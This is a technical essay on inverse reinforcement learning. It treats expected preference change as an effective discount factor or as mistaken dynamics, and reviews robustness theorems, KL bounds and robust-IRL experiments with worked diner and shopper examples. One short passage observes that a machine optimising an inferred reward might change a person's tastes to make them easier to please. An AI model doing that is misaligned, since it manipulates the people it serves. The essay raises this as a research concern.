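In the examples so far, people whose preferences drift act as if their current preferences will last, but in practice people often expect the change. Someone who expects to give up meat, as in the earlier example of the roast, can look as if they care less about the future. Under certain conditions, an expected change in preferences affects behaviour in exactly the same way as a lower discount factor, so the theorems about wrong discount factors apply to it.

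### The effective discount factor

Economists and zoologists have long treated risk as a reason to discount. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the berries first, so the bird should value them less the longer it has to wait. If the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, called the hazard rate, is constant, the bird should discount at that rate. The derivation below extends this argument to preferences that may change.

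Suppose that after each step there is a probability h that a person's reward function R gives way to another, and that the person knows this. Let C be the value that their present self places on everything that follows the change, and suppose that nothing they do now affects C. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ(1 − h) V(S') + γhC ],

where V(S') is the value of the best action in the next state if R is still in place. The last term is the same for every action in every state. Its total effect is to add γhC / (1 − γ(1 − h)) to every Q-value, which changes no choice. Without it, this is the ordinary equation for Q\* with γ(1 − h) in place of γ.

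The person therefore acts exactly like someone with the same reward function, no expectation of change and a discount factor of γ(1 − h). This holds for the optimality and Boltzmann-rational models because they depend only on differences between Q-values. It also holds for the maximal-causal-entropy model, because adding a constant to every soft Q-value adds the same constant to the soft value of the state.

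With γ = 0.98 and h = 0.01, the effective discount factor is 0.9702. A reward 30 steps away counts for 55 per cent of an immediate one if the person expects no change, and for 40 per cent if they expect change.

### What the derivation assumes

Anticipated change can be treated as a wrong discount factor only if the chance of change is the same everywhere. A diner who thinks that a visit to a slaughterhouse might put her off meat discounts what follows the visit more heavily than what follows an evening at home, so no single discount factor describes her. She may also avoid the visit just to keep her tastes as they are.

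The person must also expect the change for it to lower her discount factor. A diner who does not foresee becoming vegetarian discounts by 0.98 until the change happens, so an analyst who corrected the discount factor to 0.9702 would introduce an error. The discount factor depends on the person's own estimate of h, so someone who wrongly expects to change still acts on the lower one.

The most demanding assumption is that C is constant. Suppose instead that the present self places a value W(s') on being in state s' when the change happens. Substituting W(S') for C shows that the person acts on the reward

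R(s, a, s') + γh W(s')

with discount factor γ(1 − h). The extra term is harmless only if W is the same in every state, or if its variation happens not to affect any choice. A diner who cares how her future self will eat gives a higher W to states in which she has learned to cook lentils. One who dreads giving up meat might sign a long contract with a butcher. Both are preparing for the change, and a lower discount factor does not reproduce either kind of preparation.

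A discount factor multiplies every reward at a given delay by the same positive number, so it cannot represent an expected reversal of preference, which can make a positive reward negative. Suppose a diner is offered a meat dish for delivery t days from now. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each day that she will permanently come to dislike meat as much as she now likes it. If she judges the dish by her tastes on the day it arrives, its expected value is proportional to 2(0.99)^t − 1. This is negative from day 69 onwards, so she would pay to avoid a dish that she would enjoy today.

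Gradual change usually can't be treated as a wrong discount factor either. If she expects to move slowly from meat to fish, future meat dishes lose value while future fish dishes gain it. The exception is when all her preferences fade at the same rate. If every reward shrinks by 1 per cent a day and she judges each day by her preferences on that day, a reward t days away counts for (0.98 × 0.99)^t. Under the optimality model, she then behaves exactly like someone with a discount factor of 0.9702. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, her choices also become noisier every day, so her policy is not stationary.

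### When the person does not know the hazard

Few people could say how likely their tastes are to change tomorrow. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from the fact that a known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting, while the choices of experimental subjects look more like responses to a hazard that falls with delay. His explanation is that the hazard is constant but people do not know what it is. As the essay *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains, a 60 per cent chance of still receiving a reward makes the offer worth 60 per cent of the reward, so the probability of survival can serve as a discount function. Sozou's proposal is to average that probability over an exponential distribution of possible hazards. If the mean hazard is k, the average is

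∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting. The discount factor falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays, because a preference that has lasted a long time has probably always had a low hazard of change. The table applies hyperbolic discounting to preferences and combines it with ordinary discounting at γ = 0.98.

| Steps away | No change expected | Known hazard of 0.01 | Unknown hazard with mean 0.01 |
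|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.545 | 0.403 | 0.420 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.066 |

No exponential fits the last column exactly, and non-exponential discounting can make people change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit of 30 arrives a step after that. With a discount function of 1/(1 + t), the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a reversal, a result Skalse and Abate trace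 to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz.

They distinguish three ways of responding. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership and then doesn't use it. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't use it, so they never join. An observer could easily mistake the naïve person for someone whose preferences have changed, even though the reward function stayed the same.

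Uncertainty about the hazard does not by itself make anyone behave like the naïve gym member. Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with tax returns. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when April comes they put it off. Sozou's model does not predict this reversal, because if the person updates by Bayes' rule, the relative value of two dated rewards stays the same as time passes, and the person keeps to the February plan. Dasgupta and Maskin slightly overstate the case when they argue that the model predicts the opposite of procrastination because the longer the task has failed to go away, the lower the hazard seems and the less reason there is to postpone.

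A person who is unsure how changeable their preferences are learns from their own stability. With k = 0.01, the expected hazard falls to 0.005 after 100 steps without a change. The person becomes more patient and behaves differently, although what they want has not changed. They are resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense. The naïve and sophisticated models produce stationary policies, and Skalse and Abate characterise exactly what can be inferred about the reward from each. A resolute person may need a policy that depends on time, and Skalse and Abate leave that case open.

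They also leave open what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong discount function, but they prove that knowing the right one is not always enough to find an optimal policy. Their result covers environments in which every run ends within a fixed number of steps and the person has some control over where they go. If the person's weight on a reward one step away differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. With the unknown hazard in the table, that weight is 0.970, so even an analyst who modelled the person's uncertainty perfectly could not be sure of finding an optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.98.

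### No error in the discount factor is small enough

The robustness theorems cover the case of a known, constant hazard. Here the algorithm tries to infer the person's current reward, assuming a discount factor of γ_1 = 0.98, while the person acts on γ_2 = 0.9702. Skalse and Abate's fourth theorem applies to any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard models. If γ_1 and γ_2 differ at all, the model with γ_1 is not ε-robust to misspecification with γ_2 for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where some action affects what happens next, whatever discount factor γ_3 we use to compute the STARC distance.

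Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with the kind of three-state environment that illustrated potential shaping, with a direct route and a detour through a middle state. Suppose that entering the middle state costs 9.75, leaving it pays 10, and the direct route pays nothing. The detour is worth

−9.75 + 0.98 × 10 = 0.05

to someone who expects their preferences to last, and

−9.75 + 0.9702 × 10 = −0.048

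to someone who expects a 1 per cent chance of change at each step. A Boltzmann-rational person of the second kind takes the detour 48.8 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumes 0.98 infers that the detour is worth −0.048. At that discount factor the true reward favours the detour, so the estimate ranks the two routes in the wrong order and its STARC distance from the truth is 1.

The general proof uses reward functions that make the person indifferent between the two routes. Suppose entering the middle state gives a reward of 0.9702x and leaving it gives −x. At a discount factor of 0.9702 these cancel, so the person takes each route half the time, whatever x is. At 0.98 the detour is worth −0.0098x. People with x = 1 and x = −1 therefore behave identically but have opposite rankings at 0.98, which are a distance of 1 apart. The algorithm must give the same answer for both people, so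 its answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

If we compute the distance at 0.9702 instead, the result is worse. Suppose the reward is 0.98x for entering the middle state and −x for leaving it. The assumed model predicts indifference for every x, but at 0.9702 the sign of x determines the ranking. The algorithm cannot distinguish x = 1 from x = −1 even when its model is correct, so it fails the definition's second condition for every ε below 1. The appropriate discount factor depends on what the machine is meant to do. Planning with 0.9702 serves the person's present preferences for as long as they are likely to last, while planning with 0.98 treats them as permanent. The theorem rules out a useful guarantee in both cases.

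Capping the size of rewards does not rule out these examples, because the STARC distance ignores scale. Dividing x by a thousand brings the reward functions under almost any cap but leaves them as far apart as before. A smaller h does not help either, for the same reason. When h is one in a million, the detour's value differs by only about 0.000001x between the two discount factors, but the sign of that difference still determines the ranking. Requiring a minimum strength of preference also fails by itself, because x can be as large as we like.

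A cap and a minimum together can work if the true reward meets both. The required restriction is easy to calculate in the three-state environment, although Skalse and Abate do not do so. Suppose the reward for leaving the middle state is at most M in size, and the true advantage of one route over the other, at a discount factor of 0.98, is at least m. The wrong discount factor shifts the inferred advantage by at most 0.0098M, so the ranking is right whenever M is less than about 102 times m. At h = 0.001, the limit is about 1,020 times m. The remaining errors affect people who weigh large losses now against slightly larger gains later, as in the example, where M is 200 times m.

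### What a machine loses by acting on the estimate

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but a machine that can optimise fully needs only a reward that identifies the best one. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred reward at discount factor 0.98 has the same best actions as the true reward at 0.9702, because the algorithm fits it to the same choice probabilities. A machine that optimises the inferred reward at 0.98 therefore acts as the person would if they always chose their best action, and it loses no value when judged at the person's effective discount factor of 0.9702.

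Judged at 0.98, it can lose something, but a short argument that does not come from Skalse and Abate limits how much. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, switching from γ(1 − h) to γ changes the value of any policy by at most

R_max · (1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))).

The machine's loss is at most twice this. Dividing that bound by 2R_max/(1 − γ), the most that could be at stake, gives γh / (1 − γ(1 − h)), which is 33 per cent at h = 0.01 and 4.7 per cent at h = 0.001. This guarantee does improve as the hazard falls. It covers only a machine that optimises fully in the environment where the algorithm collected its data. If much less than the maximum is at stake there, the loss can be a larger share of what is at stake.

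### A bound of 493 nats

Hong and colleagues treat a low discount factor as a human bias, which they call myopia. Their main bound on the error in the inferred reward depends on the KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour, which their Corollary 5 limits when the only mistake is the discount factor:

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ_1 − γ_2| / ((1 − γ_1)(1 − γ_2)),

where |A| is the number of actions. The bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor when that error is small, which sounds much more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and the same two discount factors, it gives

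2 × 5 × 3 × 0.0098 / (0.02 × 0.0298) ≈ 493 nats.

A nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural. With rewards between −3 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, two actions can differ in soft Q-value by at most 300. The model therefore gives every action a probability of at least e^(−300)/5, so no behaviour can diverge from it by more than 302 nats. The corollary's limit of 493 nats is higher than this maximum, so it excludes no behaviour. To bring the limit down to 1 nat, h would have to be below about one in 73,000.

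The printed proof has a small gap and gives a looser bound than necessary. It bounds the soft value of a state by R_max/(1 − γ), which omits the entropy bonus of up to log |A| per step. The result still holds, because subtracting log |A|/(1 − γ) from every soft value does not change any choice and brings the values within the stated limit. The proof then sums the differences in Q-value over all the actions, although the largest difference would be enough. Using the largest one removes the factor |A| and reduces the bound to 99 nats, which is no longer vacuous but still far too large to be useful.

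Hong and colleagues' experiment on myopia gave much better results than the bound would suggest. A simulated demonstrator moved around three eight-by-four grids containing walls and lava. It could aim for a goal worth 3 or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1, and 30 per cent of its moves went in a different direction from the one it chose. The algorithm assumed a discount factor of 0.98, while the demonstrator acted on lower ones and so favoured the waypoint. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence in behaviour, and small divergences led to small errors.

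The design explains much of this. The algorithm had to learn only one number, the value of the goal, and could choose only values between 1 and 4. Since the true value was 3, the error could never exceed 2. More importantly, every permitted reward function gave rewards only at the goal or the waypoint. This excluded the troublesome reward functions in Skalse and Abate's proof, which give a reward for entering a state and a penalty of almost the same size for leaving it.

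In a simplified version of the task, the error under such a restriction is mild. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person makes a single choice between 3 units of reward 15 steps away and 1 unit 5 steps away. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9702, they choose the larger reward with 74 per cent probability. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and is given the value of the smaller reward infers that the larger one is worth 2.64. This estimate is 12 per cent too low, but it ranks the two options correctly.

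The experiment and the theorem therefore agree. A wrong discount factor does limited damage when the analyst already knows where rewards occur, but it can reverse the ranking when the algorithm must infer this from behaviour. In the second case, a good fit doesn't show that the discount factor is right, because the Boltzmann-rational model fits the behaviour exactly whatever discount factor it assumes. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the data that the person expects to change.

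### The reward that comes afterwards

Even if the analyst knows h and uses the right discount factor, 0.9702, the algorithm recovers only what the person wants now, up to differences that do not affect the ranking at that discount factor. With h = 0.01, the chance that this reward is already out of date passes one half after 69 steps, and what replaces it cannot be inferred from h. One diner may come to prefer fish slightly to meat, a STARC distance of 0.091 in the earlier three-dish example, while another may reverse all her preferences, a distance of 1. If they have the same tastes today, expect to change at the same rate and are indifferent to what follows the change, they behave identically until it happens. Any guarantee about the new reward has to come from the results on change after data collection, which require a limit on how far preferences move.

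The future reward is missing from the data only because of the assumption of indifference. A person who prepares for the change reveals something about what they expect to want, through the extra term γhW(s'). But an algorithm that assumes fixed preferences attributes that term to the person's current preferences. If the diner learns to cook lentils because she expects to be vegetarian next year, the algorithm infers that she likes cooking lentils now.

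## Changing tastes as wrong dynamics

A person whose tastes change can still have a fixed reward function if we count taste as part of the state. Someone who wants a large dinner when hungry and a small one when full has a single preference about dinners that depends on hunger, and their hunger varies. On this view, a change in preferences is a change of state, and the error to worry about is being wrong about how the state evolves.

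### Taste as part of the state

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the general case for this approach in a 1977 paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed treating tastes as stable and looking for the changed circumstances behind an apparent change of taste. In one of their examples, people come to love music because listening builds their ability to appreciate it. Later hours of listening are worth more to them, although their underlying preferences stay the same.

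In a Markov decision process, the state becomes a pair made up of the person's situation and their taste. A fixed reward function applies to these pairs, and the transition function describes how both parts change. The reward at time t, R_t, is the fixed function with the person's taste at time t filled in.

Suppose an evening at the opera has a reward of −1 for a novice and 1 for anyone who has been before. An observer who ignores experience sees the novice come to like opera after disliking it. If experience is part of the state, one reward function covers both the dislike and the liking. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going every evening is worth −1 + 9 = 8 to the novice, so a novice who plans ahead will go.

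Changing tastes cause no misspecification if the algorithm and the person both know how the person's taste evolves, the algorithm observes that taste, and the person judges each future moment by the taste they will have then. The problem is then an ordinary one with more states, and the Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy models recover the exact ranking of policies. In practice, the algorithm often cannot observe taste, and even when it can, the person may misjudge how their tastes will change.

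Enlarging the state also brings policies that alter the person's tastes into the ranking, so a machine might do well by making the person easier to please. As Carroll and colleagues noted, including a person's state of mind in the model does not settle which of the person's tastes should count.

### Shopping while hungry

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. In the simplest version of their model, a person predicts the reward of a future meal as

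(1 − α) · (reward given their future taste) + α · (reward given their present taste),

where α is between 0 and 1. Someone who correctly understood rewards, but believed that their taste would stay the same with probability α and otherwise follow its true course, would make the same prediction. For choices about the next period, projection bias is therefore exactly a mistake about dynamics.

The match is less exact at longer delays. In the economists' model, the weight on present taste is α however far away the meal is. If the person instead believes their tastes have a chance α of staying the same in each period, the weight falls to α² after two periods and α³ after three.

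Suppose a shopper buys each dinner the evening before. She is hungry on a quarter of evenings, whatever she did the previous day. Compared with a small dinner, a large one is worth 4 more if she is hungry when she eats it and 2 less if she is full. Its expected advantage is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5, so the small one is the better choice on average. But she has projection bias with α = 0.5 and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

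| When she shops | Chance of hunger tomorrow, in her judgement | Expected advantage of a large dinner, in her judgement | Probability of buying large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.625 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Full | 0.125 | −1.25 | 0.22 |
| Either, if she judged correctly | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

An algorithm that assumes she judges correctly infers that when she is hungry in the evening, she wants a large dinner for the next day. The STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is 0.76. A machine that optimises the inferred reward buys a large dinner every time she is hungry, and she loses a quarter of what is at stake.

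The size of the error depends on how much hunger matters to her. The advantage of a large dinner differs by 6 between hungry and full evenings, and on hungry evenings she overestimates the chance of hunger by 0.375. This raises the inferred advantage by 6 × 0.375 = 2.25, from −0.5 to 1.75. If she overestimated the chance by only 0.01, the inferred advantage would rise by 0.06 and the ranking would be right.

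### No error in the dynamics is small enough

That reassurance depends on the particular rewards in the example. Skalse and Abate's fifth theorem covers all reward functions and is as negative as their theorem on discount factors. It applies to every behavioural model that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones. If the algorithm assumes a transition function τ_1 and the person acts on a different one, τ_2, the assumed model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds no matter how close τ_1 and τ_2 are or which transition function we use to compute the STARC distance.

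The shopper example shows why. Suppose that, for some number x, a large dinner bought on a hungry evening is worth 3x more than a small one if she turns out to be hungry and 5x less if she turns out to be full. All her other rewards are 0. She believes the chance of hunger is 0.625, so the two outcomes cancel and she is indifferent, whatever x is. At the true chance of 0.25, a large dinner is worth 3x less than a small one. As with a wrong discount factor, people with x = 1 and x = −1 therefore behave identically but have opposite true rankings, so the algorithm's answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

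If she believed the chance was 0.26, rewards of 0.74x and −0.26x would cancel in the same way. At the true chance they would leave a difference of −0.01x, and the sign of x would still determine the ranking. If we computed the distance with her beliefs instead of the true odds, the assumed model would fail for every ε below 1, as it did for discount factors.

The two transition functions need to differ for only one action in one state. Skalse and Abate point out that if the transition functions differ for every action in every state, two reward functions can be equivalent under one transition function while the second reward function has any ranking of policies under the other.

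They illustrate the theorem with a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Under one transition function, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. Under the other, the grid is slippery: an agent that chooses right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Consider two reward functions:

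- One gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward one.
- The other gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left.

Moves straight up or down earn nothing under either function. On the slippery grid, both functions give an average reward of 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left, and 0 for choosing up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. Without slipping, one rewards the agent for going right and the other for going left.

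### Rewards that ignore the outcome

These examples use rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Many algorithms require rewards to depend only on the state and the action, which rules out S'-redistribution because reward can no longer be moved between outcomes. Skalse and Abate's framework allows such restrictions, and they suggest that excluding troublesome pairs of reward functions might restore robustness. They do not work out this case, but a short extension of their argument shows that the restriction is usually not enough.

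Potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged if we use the expected potential of the next state:

R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).

The expectation depends on the transition function, so shaping that cancels under the person's beliefs may not cancel under the true dynamics.

To see this, let the shopper's state include the dinner she bought yesterday, and record its reward when she eats it. With γ = 0.9, suppose she gets 0.5625x from buying a large dinner while hungry, 0.1125x from buying one while full, and −x from eating one while hungry. She expects each purchase to lose as much tomorrow, after discounting, as it gains today, so she is indifferent for every x. At the true odds, the expected discounted loss is only 0.225x, so buying large has a net value of 0.3375x when she is hungry and −0.1125x when she is full. As before, x = 1 and x = −1 produce the same behaviour but opposite rankings,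 so no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

The same argument works whenever the set of trivial state-action rewards differs between the two transition functions. It doesn't work, for example, in an environment where no action affects what happens next. A person choosing by state-action rewards doesn't need a forecast there, so a wrong forecast does no harm.

Under a stricter assumption, the reward depends only on the size of the dinner and how hungry she is when she eats it. If she judged correctly, she would then buy the same dinners whether she was hungry or full when she bought them. She does not, so no permitted reward explains her behaviour and the definition's third condition fails.

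A maximum-likelihood fit still does well here. She buys large on 38 per cent of all evenings, and the algorithm infers from this an expected advantage of −0.49, almost exactly the true −0.5. Her forecast is right on average because she overestimates tomorrow's hunger when hungry and underestimates it when full. If the data covered only hungry evenings, the algorithm would infer 1.75 and reverse the ranking.

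### How the planning horizon matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the paper by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, treats mistaken beliefs about dynamics as a human bias. Its Corollary 4 limits the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the behaviour that the algorithm expects:

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. Δ_P is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities of next states. Judging a 25 per cent chance of hunger to be 26 per cent gives Δ_P = 0.02, because the chance of being full is also off by one percentage point.

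The proof gives a looser bound than necessary because, like the corresponding proof for discount factors, it sums an error over all actions when using the largest error would be enough. If D is the largest error in any soft Q-value, then D ≤ γ R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)², and the divergence is at most 2D. By Hoeffding's lemma, the divergence is also at most D²/2, which is smaller than 2D when D is below 4. The table compares these bounds with the largest divergence that any behaviour could have from the model, for two actions, R_max = 1 and Δ_P = 0.02.

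| γ | Corollary 4 (nats) | Sharper bound (nats) | Largest possible divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.0008 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.62 | 20.0 |
| 0.98 | 200 | 98 | 100.0 |

If a person looks only a few steps ahead, misjudging by one percentage point barely affects their behaviour. At γ = 0.98, a small error at each step can add up over a long future, so the printed bound excludes nothing and the sharper one excludes almost nothing.

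A machine's loss is similarly bounded. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a machine that fully optimises the inferred reward takes the actions that the person believed were best. If rewards depend only on states and actions, its loss under the true dynamics is at most a fraction γΔ_P/(1 − γ) of the largest possible loss, 2R_max/(1 − γ). For the three rows of the table, that fraction is 2, 18 and 98 per cent. This bound follows from standard inequalities and does not come from either paper.

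For a small divergence to guarantee a small error in reward values, the likelihood must also be strongly concave. The earlier argument for the maximal-causal-entropy model required the algorithm to use the right dynamics. Here it does, because only the person is mistaken about them, so the argument still applies when the strength of preferences has an upper limit. As before, a small error in reward values guarantees the right ranking only if the target preference is strong enough. In Skalse and Abate's proof, the preference is too weak when the error in the dynamics is small, because the rewards nearly cancel at the true odds.

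### People who overrate their control

Psychologists have found that people overestimate their control over random events. Hong and colleagues model this illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to 1. As n grows, the person becomes more certain that the likeliest outcome will happen. If a move succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in one of three other directions with equal probability, a person with n = 2 believes it succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

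They tested the effect in the same three grids that they used for myopia. The simulated demonstrator underestimated the 30 per cent chance that a move would go astray, and so preferred the distant goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach. The divergence in behaviour grew less than proportionally with the error in this belief, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. For the same mistake about dynamics, both the reward error and the divergence rose faster in one grid than in the others, so divergence predicted reward error better than the size of the mistake did.

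The result has the same limits as the myopia experiment, because the algorithm again had to infer only the value of the goal. A demonstrator who underestimates the danger should appear to value the goal more than they do, but the algorithm could overestimate this value by at most 1, because its estimate was capped at 4.

A test in Lunar Lander gave similar results. The simulated pilots had wrong beliefs about how strongly the thrusters accelerated the craft, and the algorithm inferred the location of the landing pad from 10,000 observations at a time. The human players seem to have made similar mistakes. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. But neither they nor the simulated pilots had to predict their own tastes, so the experiments do not show how large people's errors are when they predict hunger or habit.

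### When the dynamics really differ

The person may be right about how their tastes evolve while the algorithm is wrong. Suppose a shopper takes an appetite suppressant during data collection and stops before a machine starts buying her dinners. She knew her odds of being hungry while taking it, but an algorithm that uses her later odds assumes the wrong dynamics. Theorem 5 still applies because it depends only on the difference between the two transition functions.

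Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study this situation in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They consider machines that learn from an expert in a different environment, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in another car. Their learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did and is otherwise as random as possible. They assume that rewards depend only on states, because the best action for reaching a goal can change with the dynamics.

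They bound the performance of the learned policy and leave the error in the inferred reward aside. Compared with a learner whose expert had the right dynamics, the learner loses at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities, like Δ_P. With d = 0.02, this is 1 per cent of the most that could be at stake when γ = 0.5, and 49 per cent when γ = 0.98. The result is compatible with Theorem 5 because a policy can perform well even if the reward behind it ranks other policies wrongly. It also needs a policy that reproduces the expert's visits in the learner's environment, and Viano and colleagues give a condition for one to exist.

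The robust algorithm assumes that the expert's dynamics lie within some distance of the learner's. It trains the learner against an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. The algorithm alternates between solving this game and adjusting the reward until the learner and opponent together visit each state as often as the expert does.

One of their examples shows why this can help. An expert chooses an action that should lead to a good state, but in the expert's environment it leads to a bad state 10 per cent of the time. In the learner's environment the action always works. A standard learner matches how often the expert visits each state, so it chooses the bad state 10 per cent of the time. With the right α, the robust learner attributes those failures to the opponent and always chooses the good state.

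The general guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. The bound for the robust algorithm adds 2(1 − α)R_max/(1 − γ)² to the bound for the standard one, although Viano and colleagues show that the robust bound can be tighter when the learner cannot match the expert's visits. In their grid experiments, the standard algorithm got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to the ideal. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust algorithm was sometimes slightly worse. The main plots show its results for the best-performing α, which an analyst could not identify this way without knowing the true reward. The analyst could instead choose α using a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. For tastes, this means estimating how the person's hunger or habits changed during data collection.

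### Learning a reward that transfers

If an analyst knows both transition functions, behaviour under one may reveal rewards that can't be identified from behaviour under the other. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that behaviour under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine a state-action reward up to a constant. A record of the shopper both on and off the suppressant could therefore reveal more than a longer record of either period alone.

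In one setting, the learner can choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. It first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. After the first pass, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment can bring an additional loss if parts of the reward that matter there are not revealed by any of the available environments, and more demonstrations in those environments cannot remove this loss.

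Experiments by Villin and colleagues show that demonstrations from a variety of environments can reduce the worst loss. They trained on sets of ten random environments and tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the training environments were all about equally different from one another, the worst loss was 0.03 with their method, 0.03 with equal numbers of demonstrations in each environment, and 0.18 with demonstrations in only one. When some environments were much more distinctive than others, these losses were 0.14, 0.20 and 0.24, so the learner's choice of environments mattered more. RIME, an earlier method that learns a single robust policy by imitating experts in several environments, also had a worst loss of 0.24 in that case.

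These guarantees assume that the expert knows each environment's dynamics and acts on them. Villin and colleagues extend them to imperfect experts, with an additional error proportional to how much the expert loses by acting imperfectly. A shopper with projection bias would misjudge her future hunger both on and off the suppressant, so observing her in both periods might not remove that error.

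## Preference change that fits none of these classes

A change of taste counts as a change of state only if the algorithm records the taste, and often it doesn't. Preferences can also change without limit, or change because of the machine that acts on the inferred reward. Each of these changes violates an assumption of the robustness theorems.

### A taste that the algorithm does not record

Suppose a diner goes through phases of craving meat and phases of craving vegetables. Each phase lasts about a month, and the two kinds take up equal time over a year. She likes fish fairly well throughout. Each day the algorithm receives only the menu, which never changes, and her order. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

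| | Meat | Fish | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in a meat phase | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward in a vegetable phase | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean reward | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of orders in a meat phase | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Share of orders over the year | 36.7% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Inferred reward | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The inferred reward ranks fish last, although she never does and fish is her best dish on average. The STARC distance from the estimate to her reward is 0.80 in either phase, and to her mean reward it is 1. A machine that optimises the estimate might order meat every day, which is worth 2 per meal over the year, while fish every day would be worth 3.

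This case violates the premise that her reward is a function of the recorded transition, because ordering meat from the same menu is worth 4 to her in one month and 0 in another. Changing the transition function or discount factor doesn't help, because the standard models would still return a stationary policy on the recorded states. Under such a policy, her order today would not help predict her order tomorrow. In fact, she orders meat about 70 per cent of the time on the day after she orders it, compared with 37 per cent overall.

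Her pooled orders are still trivially a δ-perturbation, since no two policies differ by more than 1. But they differ from her current behaviour by 35 percentage points, far more than the earlier bound for a three-dish menu allows.

The Boltzmann-rational model fits her pooled orders perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that her preferences changed. The failure is easier to see with a model that assumes every action is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that if a person alternates between conflicting subgoals, a search for one reward that makes all their actions optimal is likely to return zero everywhere. They instead fit a separate reward to each stretch of the record, which requires knowing when the goals changed.

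The problem also arises when people are asked to compare options. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data "hidden context". One of their examples is an annotator whose preferences depend on the month, when the algorithm ignores the date. They prove that the usual method, which fits a Boltzmann model to pairwise comparisons, ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning a comparison with another option. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

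For example, suppose the diner always picks whichever of two dishes she prefers at the time. Her ranking in one phase is the reverse of her ranking in the other, so every dish wins half its comparisons and the method rates all three equally. If fish were worth 1 to her instead of 3, she would make the same choices, but fish would have the lowest mean reward instead of the highest.

### Recording more about the person

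One response is to record the diner's phase, or enough of her history to reveal it. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would output if the person were asked how they now evaluate each transition. By that definition, the diner's phases change her reward function if the algorithm ignores them, but they need not if it records them. A better record can therefore turn the problem back into one about dynamics.

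Recording history directly in the state soon becomes impractical. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) studies thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 positions. Treating the last two positions as the state gives 16,129 states, and using the last three gives more than two million. Thirst and fatigue build up over far longer periods than these short histories cover.

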